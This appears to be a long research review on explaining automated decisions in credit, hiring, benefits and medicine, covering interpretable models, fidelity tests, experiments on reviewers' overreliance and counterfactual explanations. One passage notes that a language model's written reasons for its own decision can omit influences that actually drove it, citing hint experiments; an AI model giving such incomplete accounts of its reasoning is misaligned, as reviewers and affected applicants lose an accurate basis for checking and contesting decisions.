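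The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Sudjianto and Burakov describe how this can happen. A traditional scorecard assigns the same value to using 85% of a credit limit whether the borrower has a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. More complex models can treat the two cases differently. In their simulated data, a short credit history was a good sign for some applicants and a bad sign for others, and the standard scorecard values often didn't reflect this.

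A modeller who notices such a pattern can often add a line to the scorecard for the combination, so the loss of accuracy depends partly on how hard she looks for these patterns. Rudin argues that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as incomes and payment records. Her claim is much more plausible for credit scoring than for recognising images, and a bank can test it by building both kinds of model from its own records. If lawmakers adopted Babic and Cohen's presumption in favour of interpretable models, it would be sensible to make the bank publish the difference in accuracy between the two.

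Leonelli objects that Rudin's advice comes from a time when organisations could still choose which kind of model to use. A decision tree cannot replace a language model if the task is to read letters and medical reports. Leonelli would use the language model to extract the facts and leave the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts fix beforehand. In a claim for benefits, the network would always use employment, income, residency and contributions, and anyone could inspect how it combined them.

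Leonelli acknowledges that the step from text to variables is the weak point. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network draws valid inferences from the wrong income. This mistake is easier to deal with, though, because a claimant who sees "income: €2,900" can compare it with her payslip.

### What a fidelity test could accept

American creditors must already give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers have many tests that a legislator could use to measure this accuracy, but the tests conflict. Shanklin and colleagues show that three common tests can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

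One test deletes the inputs the explanation names and checks whether the score changes. A second keeps only those inputs and checks whether the score stays the same. Suppose a model penalises anyone with an unpaid debt or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the debt fails the first test, because the default still triggers the penalty, but passes the second. If the model penalised only people with both problems, the same explanation would pass the first test and fail the second.

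Shanklin and colleagues work through a case in which this affects the applicant, involving a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 units equally, 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons names the late payments and the credit applications. Yet removing the heavy credit use alone would lower her risk by 4, more than removing either of the reasons in the letter. If the figure for her credit use is wrong, the letter gives her no reason to check it.

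The test therefore has to match the purpose of the explanation. If an explanation is meant to help people find mistakes and contest decisions, the most useful claims are about what the real model would have done with different data.

Interpretable models could pass such a test easily. An examiner would repeat the scorecard's calculation and confirm that the bank had used the scorecard for the decision, not a more complex model that the scorecard imitates.

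A counterfactual explanation such as "Without this debt, we would have approved your loan" could also pass, because an examiner with the logged data and model version could confirm it on the real model. The bank would have to try removing entries both one at a time and in pairs, because in the case of the debt and the default, removing only one changes nothing. A file with 20 negative entries has 190 pairs, which a computer can check almost at once. The explanation should claim only what was checked, since Günther and colleagues' results mean that the check guarantees nothing about slightly different applications.

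Feature attributions could pass only if the regulator first specified the comparison group, the treatment of combined effects and a sample large enough to give the same reasons on every run. They would then accurately measure a defined quantity, but they would still be poor advice on what to change, so a regulator should not let lenders present them as such advice. For a local approximation such as LIME's, the regulator could set a minimum score on Doshi-Velez and colleagues' measure of fidelity. Some applicants' explanations would fall below the minimum, and the bank would need another way to explain those decisions.

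A language model's written reasons for its own decision could not pass on the text alone. A bank could treat them as a draft and test each claim by changing the fact it cites and running the model again. This would catch false claims but could miss influences the text leaves out, and the hint experiments suggest that such omissions are common.

Whoever applies the test needs access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied whether outsiders could check explanations by pooling many decisions and their explanations. Their results cover LIME and similar tools but not SHAP. Each explanation describes the model only for people similar to the applicant, so checking it requires data on several such people. When the data has many inputs, there may be almost none. If an explanation covered one applicant in a million, a campaign group that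 had collected 100,000 refusal letters would probably not have another letter to compare it with. A data protection authority that can demand the model could run it on as many invented similar applicants as it needed.

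## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong outputs?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation prevents a wrong decision only if somebody uses it to spot the mistake. In a bank, the first person who can do so is the loan officer who sees the score before the refusal goes out. How much the explanation helps her depends on how well she would have spotted mistakes without it.

### How one reviewer does alone

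A reviewer can overrely on a system by accepting its wrong outputs, or underrely on it by rejecting its right ones. Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept, so a reviewer who accepts 30 of 40 wrong scores has a rate of 75%. Automation bias is one possible cause of a high rate, but a high rate doesn't prove that the reviewer deferred to the system. In a yes-or-no decision, someone who ignored the system and tossed a coin would still agree with about half of its wrong outputs.

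Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested human monitoring on 292 students at ETH Zurich in autumn 2021 (*Putting a Human in the Loop*, Oxford Law Blogs). The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers made the two estimates almost identical, and both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

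When students had to accept the estimate without changing it, they chose the model over the human source 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. Students were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they tended to make smaller changes.

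A likely reason is that the students had no information beyond the profile. If a profile made a weak student look strong, it misled the model and the reviewer in the same way. A loan officer who reads the same file as the bank's model has this problem too.

Experts are not immune. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. (The Supervisor, or EDPS, is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions.)

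### Professionals who could see the discrimination

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and to decide how much of an investment's proceeds to return to the person who had lent them the money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well.

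The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The "fair" models left both out. 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided without a system, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

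The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either system every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, and no observed automation bias.

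This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no gender preference, and those who used the generic one discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

Both groups with AI support also saw an explanation, which used LIME to grade each characteristic. A professional with the generic system might see two plus signs beside "male" and a minus sign beside "female". The researchers had explicitly warned this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but it still swayed them. Nobody saw the advice without the grades, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation reduced the discrimination, increased it or had no effect.

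The reviewers may not have seen the discrimination as a mistake. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation. An explanation can point to a factor, but the reviewer also has to know that the factor is unacceptable and that her employer wants her to act on it.

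### Clinicians and the wrong part of the X-ray

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared the same advice with and without explanations. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

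Each clinician assessed two cases alone, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. A heatmap on the X-ray showed 226 of the clinicians which areas the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the predictions. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
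|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, and this improvement of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible, but the heatmaps did not fully protect clinicians from a biased model.

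The researchers had tried to make the mistakes obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased age model highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news site, that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model. The heatmaps would probably have done well on a fidelity test, because they correctly showed that the model was using the wrong parts of the image, but the clinicians still had to recognise what that meant.

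The experiment was a web survey, and each clinician saw only three biased cases. People who used such a system every day might learn to recognize a bad heatmap. But a smaller study of specialists also found little benefit from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with an explanation as well. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

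### More agreement, right or wrong

If the system is much better than the reviewer, anything that makes her agree with it more will raise her accuracy, even if she understands nothing. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which people and the system did about equally well. More than 1,500 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

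Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's answer and confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate with the answer and confidence score, and 88% accurate when highlighted words were added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer and confidence score on any of the three tasks.

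That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes there were mostly easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so obvious errors may have made them wary of the system.

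The participants' opinions of the explanations come close to a direct measurement of false assurance. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations that an expert had prepared, with a counter-argument when the system was unsure, said its help was useful. Among those who saw only the confidence score, 57% did. On the LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. The better-liked explanations did not make people significantly more accurate. (The researchers didn't test whether the differences in opinion could be due to chance.)

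### When checking becomes cheap

By 2022, explanations seemed either to leave overreliance unchanged or to make it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that earlier experiments had used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task itself. Reading a passage takes no longer than reading an AI's explanation of it, so people have little reason to do both.

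Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance on the AI, and people chose the right exit more often.

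The form of the explanation also mattered. Participants who got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") overrelied as much as those who had no explanation. When the part of a path beyond a wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero, but their results show that people don't always defer to a computer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A simple way to put this is that a reviewer will check an output when

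*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance she thinks there is that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is what catching it is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose she believes that 10% of outputs are wrong, a check would reveal 60% of errors, and she would give up 50 minutes of her time to catch one. (The figures are invented.) A check is then worth 0.10 × 0.60 × 50 = 3 minutes to her. If it takes four minutes, she skips it.

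If an explanation cuts the time needed for a check to one minute, the reviewer will do the check. But an explanation can also make the system seem competent without making its errors easier to find. If it lowers her estimate of the chance of error from 10% to 4%, she will spend at most 1.2 minutes on a check, so she will skip even one that takes two minutes. The same explanation can have both effects, and whether it helps depends on which is larger.

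An explanation that is easy to read may still be hard to check. If it cites a phone bill that isn't the applicant's, the loan officer may not be able to tell from the explanation alone. A link to the phone company's record, with the account holder's address, would make the error easier to catch, because the officer could compare that address with the applicant's in a few seconds.

Mazes are an especially favourable case for explanations because reviewers can see whether a path crosses a wall. They can similarly check a debt, a payslip or a date, but nothing in the file shows whether a short credit history makes an applicant a bad risk.

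### Explanations that only reassure

If Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are right to worry about reasons without content, even a poor explanation should increase reliance. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment that supports this, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine learning system. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was limited but easy to understand.

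The maze experiments suggest that the effect is not universal. The written directions were of little use, yet people who received them overrelied no more than people who received no explanation. One difference is that a list of directions is tedious to read, while the clinicians' explanations were easy to follow. If ease of reading is what reassures people, a law requiring simple and clear explanations could increase reviewers' overreliance unless it also requires the explanations to be easy to check.

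*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI recommendation, shown either with or without a list of the factors behind it. The researchers measured how often people gave up a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which directly reduced these mistakes. But they also made people consider the system more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both of these were associated with more mistakes. The researchers found no comparable effect on how often people replaced a wrong first answer with a correct recommendation.

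This is good evidence that explanations can help and harm at the same time, though the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured participants' trust and sense of responsibility afterwards, so some other difference between participants might explain part of the link between these feelings and mistakes.

The balance also varies from person to person in ways that are hard to predict. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the system was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual prediction reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among people who do. An employer might well expect the opposite and give the explanations to the staff who most enjoy such thinking.

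### Recent evidence and what it replaces

Some older, more optimistic results have not held up well. A 2022 meta-analysis of nine articles found that explanations improved performance overall. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given AI advice alone (7,706 participants).

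Haag also found that the studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation, whether a feature attribution, a counterfactual or a set of similar examples, made no significant difference. A law requiring one type over another would therefore probably not help reviewers much.

Overall accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether explanations help reviewers catch errors. Suppose a system is right in 84% of cases, and its explanations raise a reviewer's accuracy by 2 points when the system is right and lower it by 10 points when the system is wrong. The net effect is 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10, or a gain of about 0.1 points. A meta-analysis would show almost no change, even though the reviewer had become much worse at catching wrong outputs.

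Individual studies still disagree. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the system was right only 58% of the time, and people who used it were right more often than that in every group, including the one without explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (2025) found that people without medical training were more likely to reach the right answer when they saw an explanation. This gain may be easier to achieve with lay readers, because an explanation can teach them something a radiologist already knows.

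The maze experiments showed in 2022 that explanations can reduce overreliance, at least in tasks where people can quickly check the explanation. The claim that explanations never do so is therefore out of date too, but the narrower finding that the standard tools rarely make checking quick still holds.

Language models have changed the explanations that reviewers are likely to see. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues found no automated method that could write reasonable explanations for LSAT questions, so one of them prepared the arguments by hand from a textbook. A current model can write such arguments immediately, for both right and wrong answers. This makes the study's result more relevant to today's systems, because the fluent written arguments made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

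There is less evidence on how well people catch a language model's errors. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) reviewed 20 papers on explanations, five of them about conversational AI. Explanations increased trust and reliance in several studies, but in others they slowed people down, added to their mental load or left trust unchanged. More trust is a benefit only if the outputs are reliable, so these results don't settle whether reviewers caught more mistakes.

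Better models also make errors rarer, which makes the reviewer's job harder. If only one output in 200 is wrong, a check by the loan officer in the earlier example would be worth 0.005 × 0.60 × 50 = 0.15 minutes, or nine seconds. She could sensibly accept nearly every output, but the few applicants with wrong scores would then get almost no protection from her review.

### Other ways to make reviewers check

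A reviewer could write down her own judgment before seeing the output. In most of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people saw the system's answer first and often used it as a starting point. They did this less on the LSAT questions, where the advice appeared in a separate panel. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers to decide before they see the output when time allows, partly because the organisation can then see how often the output changes their minds.

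Deciding first takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole task herself. It may also make her too attached to her own answer. In the hotel review experiment that Buijsman cites, people who answered first kept their original answer in most disagreements, even though the system was much more accurate than they were. Deciding first therefore suits systems that are about as accurate as their reviewers, and it may backfire when the system is more accurate.

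Other designs slow the reviewer down, for example by making her wait before she can see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with such designs reduced people's reliance on both wrong and correct predictions. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses software by staff preference might pick a less effective design.

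Warnings take less work to provide than explanations. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked people to shortlist job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Participants who had read about possible system errors checked the information more thoroughly, but reminding participants of their responsibility for the decision did not have this effect. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do both. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) also reports a benefit from warnings, in experiments where people classified fictitious tissue samples.

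The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not have this effect. One possible reason is that Kupfer and colleagues' participants could respond by checking the applicants' data more closely, while the bankers and recruiters had no more information to check. They had to decide whether gender should count, and they had a financial incentive to pick whoever would perform best.

Paying people for accuracy does seem to make them more careful when they can check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly. The higher bonus, which raises *L* in the formula, reduced overreliance. Staff appraisals could have a similar effect if they credit reviewers for catching errors, or the opposite effect if they count only the number of files cleared.

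Training can raise *p*, the reviewer's estimate of how often the system is wrong. The EDPS recommends showing staff examples of the system's failures, citing research in which experiencing failures firsthand reduced automation bias. That fits the book review result, where people apparently learned from the system's obvious mistakes.

Training wears off if staff then see months of correct outputs. The EDPS describes how airport security prevents this. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and tells the screener afterwards whether she caught them. A bank could do the same with invented applications that wrongly include another person's debt. If one file in 20 were a test, the loan officer would have a reason to keep checking however rare real errors became, and the bank would learn how many of the planted errors she missed. However, she would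 have to spend time reviewing the test files.

### Why the Supervisor still asks for explanations

The EDPS lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a flawed assumption. It warns that explanations mostly clarify routine cases and may give people false confidence in unusual ones, where they most need to intervene. Later in the same paper, it still tells organisations that a system's decisions should be explainable.

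The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers must be able to intervene, have the information they need to evaluate the output, have the authority to override it, and intend to protect the people affected. An explanation can help only with the second condition. The EDPS also prefers interpretable models for decisions such as credit scoring, where reviewers often have no independent sense of the right answer. It adds that the people affected need an explanation for their own purposes.

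Poland's public employment service met few of these conditions when it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups from 2014 to 2019. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Better explanations might have helped advisers notice more mistakes without giving them more power to correct those mistakes.

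The EDPS wants outside auditors to examine how much reviewers rely on a system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. An officer who accepts only those 950 outputs follows the system 95% of the time and catches every error. An officer who accepts 95% of outputs at random also follows it 95% of the time, but misses about 47 or 48 of the 50 errors. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to know which outputs were wrong, either from later outcomes or by planting errors.

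## Can people use explanations to challenge decisions?

If a reviewer misses an error, the applicant may be the last person who can catch it. She might want an explanation to help her understand the refusal, get a different result next time, or show that the decision was wrong. Suppose an employer's software rejects a graduate with the explanation that one more internship would have got her an interview. She now understands the rejection a little better and can look for an internship. But she still can't tell whether the software misread her CV or marked her down for something unlawful.

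*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines "recourse" as the ability to change a future decision and "contestability" as the ability to change a past one. The idea of recourse rests on the assumptions that the decision was sound and that both sides want to cooperate. Someone who contests a decision suspects it was wrong, and the organisation may not want her to find out.

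*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared company law, data protection, product safety and liability, and found that each needs explanations with different properties. Existing methods did not fully satisfy any of them, mainly because of low fidelity and poor estimates of how far to trust an explanation. The paper's list of properties that a law might require includes two that matter to anyone planning a challenge: a way to object to the explanation itself, and a format that people can save as evidence. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the act's requirements. A high rank suggests that a method could satisfy the act, but not that the person who gets the explanation could use it.

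### How software finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions and expected them to help people contest those decisions. The software starts from the applicant's data *x* and looks for an altered version *x′* that solves this problem:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ *t*

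Here *f* is the model's score, *t* is the pass mark, and *d* measures how different the two versions are. The software tries changes, runs the model on each changed version, and keeps the closest one that passes.

*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes an applicant, Bob, who scores 640 and is refused a loan. A tool called DiCE looks for several different ways he could have succeeded. It might report that Bob would have scored above 700 if he had earned 60,000 instead of 40,000, or if he had used 30% of his credit limit instead of 85%.

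Which of these changes is smaller depends on *d*. If 10,000 of income and ten percentage points of credit use each count as one step, the income change is 2 steps and the credit change is 5.5. If 2,500 of income counts as one step instead, the income change is 8 steps and the credit change, still 5.5, is smaller. A bank that sends only the closest counterfactual would then give Bob different advice, although neither he nor the model has changed.

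Developers usually restrict the search to things people can change, because an applicant can't act on an explanation such as "you would have got an interview if you were three years younger." Even when people have a sensible target, they may not know how to reach it. Huang and Grote cite research showing that the usual methods treat inputs as independent when they aren't. For example, a higher income tends to raise savings too. The researchers suggest using a model of how one change causes others to find the action that takes the least effort.

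These restrictions make counterfactuals more useful for reapplying but less useful for contesting the original decision. People can't easily change their age, sex or ethnicity, which is partly why the law often forbids decision-makers to use them. If the search leaves out age, an applicant can't learn from it that she would have been accepted had she been three years younger, though that might be her best ground for complaint. Bauer and colleagues also warn that a bank could emphasize counterfactuals that make the applicant seem responsible, such as having a higher income.

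### Which mistakes a counterfactual can expose

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that someone "can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". The demand can be for a review, a correction or a rerun. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

Counterfactuals work best for exposing discrimination. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, the closest counterfactual for a rejected applicant, Kenji, is that he would have been hired with one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if race was not the main reason for the rejection, but the standard search would give him only the advice about experience.

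Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. With *k* characteristics there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two and 1,023 for ten. A computer can run an ordinary credit model 1,023 times very quickly, though Huang and Grote worry about the computation required. A bigger obstacle is that many models don't use race as an input, but their decisions may still depend on it indirectly through postcodes. Changing an applicant's race but not her postcode would then fail to reveal the discrimination.

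Some counterfactuals help only people who have other evidence. Kyle Behm, whose low score on a personality test cost him several jobs, would have needed to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the score and that the disorder didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score and explanation might have no such evidence.

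A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, but would not have done so if he weren't vegan. That is reasonable for most vegans, who tend to get less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he can argue that he is an exception. The counterfactual helps him make this argument only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

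Counterfactuals are worst at exposing errors that arise outside the model. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio below 40%, and she calculates hers as 35%, she knows that something is wrong. (The percentages are invented.) But the search for a counterfactual might return a larger deposit instead, which would tell her nothing about the error. Even a counterfactual about her debt can hide the error if the bank gives only the change needed, such as "with €10,000 less debt", because she doesn't see the figure it started from.

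The search for a counterfactual starts from the bank's record and tests only how changes to that record would affect the model's output. If the record is false, even a counterfactual that is perfectly faithful to the model describes what would have happened to someone whose circumstances differ from the applicant's. Huang and Grote's solution is to ask applicants to confirm their data.

A German court has ordered a kind of counterfactual that makes such errors easier to find. According to Bauer and colleagues, the Regional Court of Bayreuth told a credit bureau in 2025 to disclose how much weight it gave each piece of data and what the score would have been without that piece. Because the disclosure covers every entry, the bureau can't select only a convenient one, and a debt that isn't the applicant's would be listed with its effect on the score.

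Huang and Grote would let people put their own questions to the model. Behm could have asked whether he would have got the job with a better test score, and then whether he would have got it if he were of another race. There would have to be a limit on the number of questions, because enough answers would let someone copy the model or infer private information from it. A limit is hardest on people who don't know what to ask. Behm might not have realised that his disorder was relevant, just as a patient with a headache may not know which of her habits to mention to a doctor. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose their questions, and warn against treating counterfactuals as an easy remedy that works without this help.

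This seems right for people who suspect discrimination or have unusual circumstances, but it would be an expensive way to find clerical errors, which people can often spot themselves in a list of the data used.

### When a true reason leads to another refusal

An explanation can be true and still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for American public housing who have assets above the $100,000 limit and own a home they could live in. Either fact disqualifies them. A language model, given the rules and the application, explains that their assets are too high. If the family gets its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse them because of the home.

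Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules. Four cover access to documents or computing resources, and three cover eligibility for food assistance, student aid and public housing in the United States. The models only had to explain refusals. Every decision followed fixed rules, so Arunkumar could calculate exactly whether acting on an explanation could reverse the outcome.

An explanation passes the test if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, without changing what the person asked for. Let *C* be the cited facts that the person may change, and let *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ be the separate sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal. The explanation passes exactly when

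*C* ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*.

The explanation has to include at least one fact from every reason. The family's explanation fails because it cites only the assets and leaves out the home, which is a reason on its own.

In six of the seven rule systems, when a refusal had two or more reasons, naming one of them was almost never enough. The exception was a system whose reasons all shared a fact. The table covers the three benefit programmes.

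| Programme | Possible refusals | Refusals with two or more reasons | Share of those that the person could do nothing about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | 3,108 | 2,176 | 45% |
| Student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 70% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 86% |

These figures count possible combinations of facts rather than real applicants, who may have fewer problems at once. The last column covers refusals based on facts Arunkumar treated as fixed, such as citizenship. For people refused on those grounds, the most useful explanation would be that no change will help.

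The 20 models produced 141,750 explanations. On refusals with several reasons, the strongest commercial models passed the test 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest open models 23% to 70%. The commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more reasons. The best large open model passed 97% of the time when given the rules but 58% without them, so an agency shouldn't ask a chatbot to explain a decision from the application alone.

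Checking explanations for accuracy did not reveal which ones would fail when people acted on them. Given one explanation that works and one that fails, a check on whether each names a true reason ranks the working one higher about 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. Language models used as judges also failed to tell them apart when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge ranked the working one higher 97% of the time. A regulator who tests refusal letters only for accuracy could therefore approve letters that lead people to a second refusal.

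Telling 14 open models to list every rule behind the refusal raised their pass rates by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three small models what the applicant should change made almost no difference. Those models usually proposed a specific change, but making exactly that change led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. The main test is easier to pass, because an explanation doesn't have to say which change would work. The study had no human readers, so it can't show how applicants would interpret the explanations.

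The same problem affects people who want to contest a decision. If the family proves that the agency overvalued their assets, the refusal still stands because of the home. The agency may be wrong about the home too, perhaps because it is unfit to live in, but the family doesn't know to object. The Bayreuth court's method would not help them, because removing either fact alone would not change the decision. Arunkumar recommends that explanations of benefit refusals include every reason, or at least indicate that there is more than one.

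### A legal justification for the decision

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that people refused credit need a legal justification more than a description of the model. It compares lenders to judges. A judge must set out the facts and the law and show how they lead to the result, but nobody expects her to report her brain activity or stray thoughts. In Poland, a court that relies on an expert can't simply say that the expert decided the case, and the paper argues that a bank shouldn't be able to simply say that a credit score decided the application.

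The bank would therefore have to state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and connect them in an argument that the applicant and the supervisory authorities can follow. The paper cites research in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP. They were used to facts, evidence and arguments, but the tools gave them text with some fragments highlighted.

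In the paper's credit example, a 55-year-old learns from a feature attribution that his age contributed 40% towards the rejection, and from a counterfactual that the bank would have approved him at 50 or younger. He can't change his age, and he can't tell from either explanation whether the bank was entitled to consider it. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use information about a consumer's finances that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate to the loan.

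The paper doesn't give the justification he should get instead, but one might be that the loan runs for 15 years, he plans to retire in ten, and his expected pension would not cover the repayments. He could then show that his pension is larger than the bank assumed, or ask for a ten-year loan. If the bank could say only that people over 50 default more often, he could argue that this isn't about his own finances. A justification that sets out the facts would also let him spot any that are false.

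The paper describes justification as external and persuasive, and predicts that language models could write justifications, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. The paper doesn't fully answer Babic and Cohen's objection that a justification can hide the real reason. A justification alone would probably not satisfy the GDPR, since the Court of Justice requires companies to describe the procedure they actually applied.

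The bank could reduce this risk by changing the man's retirement date in the real model and checking that the result changes. The letter should then also explain why the law allows the bank to use that date, and list all the data and their effects in case the argument leaves something out.

### How many people use the right

There seem to be no good public figures on how many people ask for an explanation of an automated decision, how many then appeal, or how many win. This makes it hard to update Edwards and Veale's observation that few ordinary people use even the simpler right to see their data.

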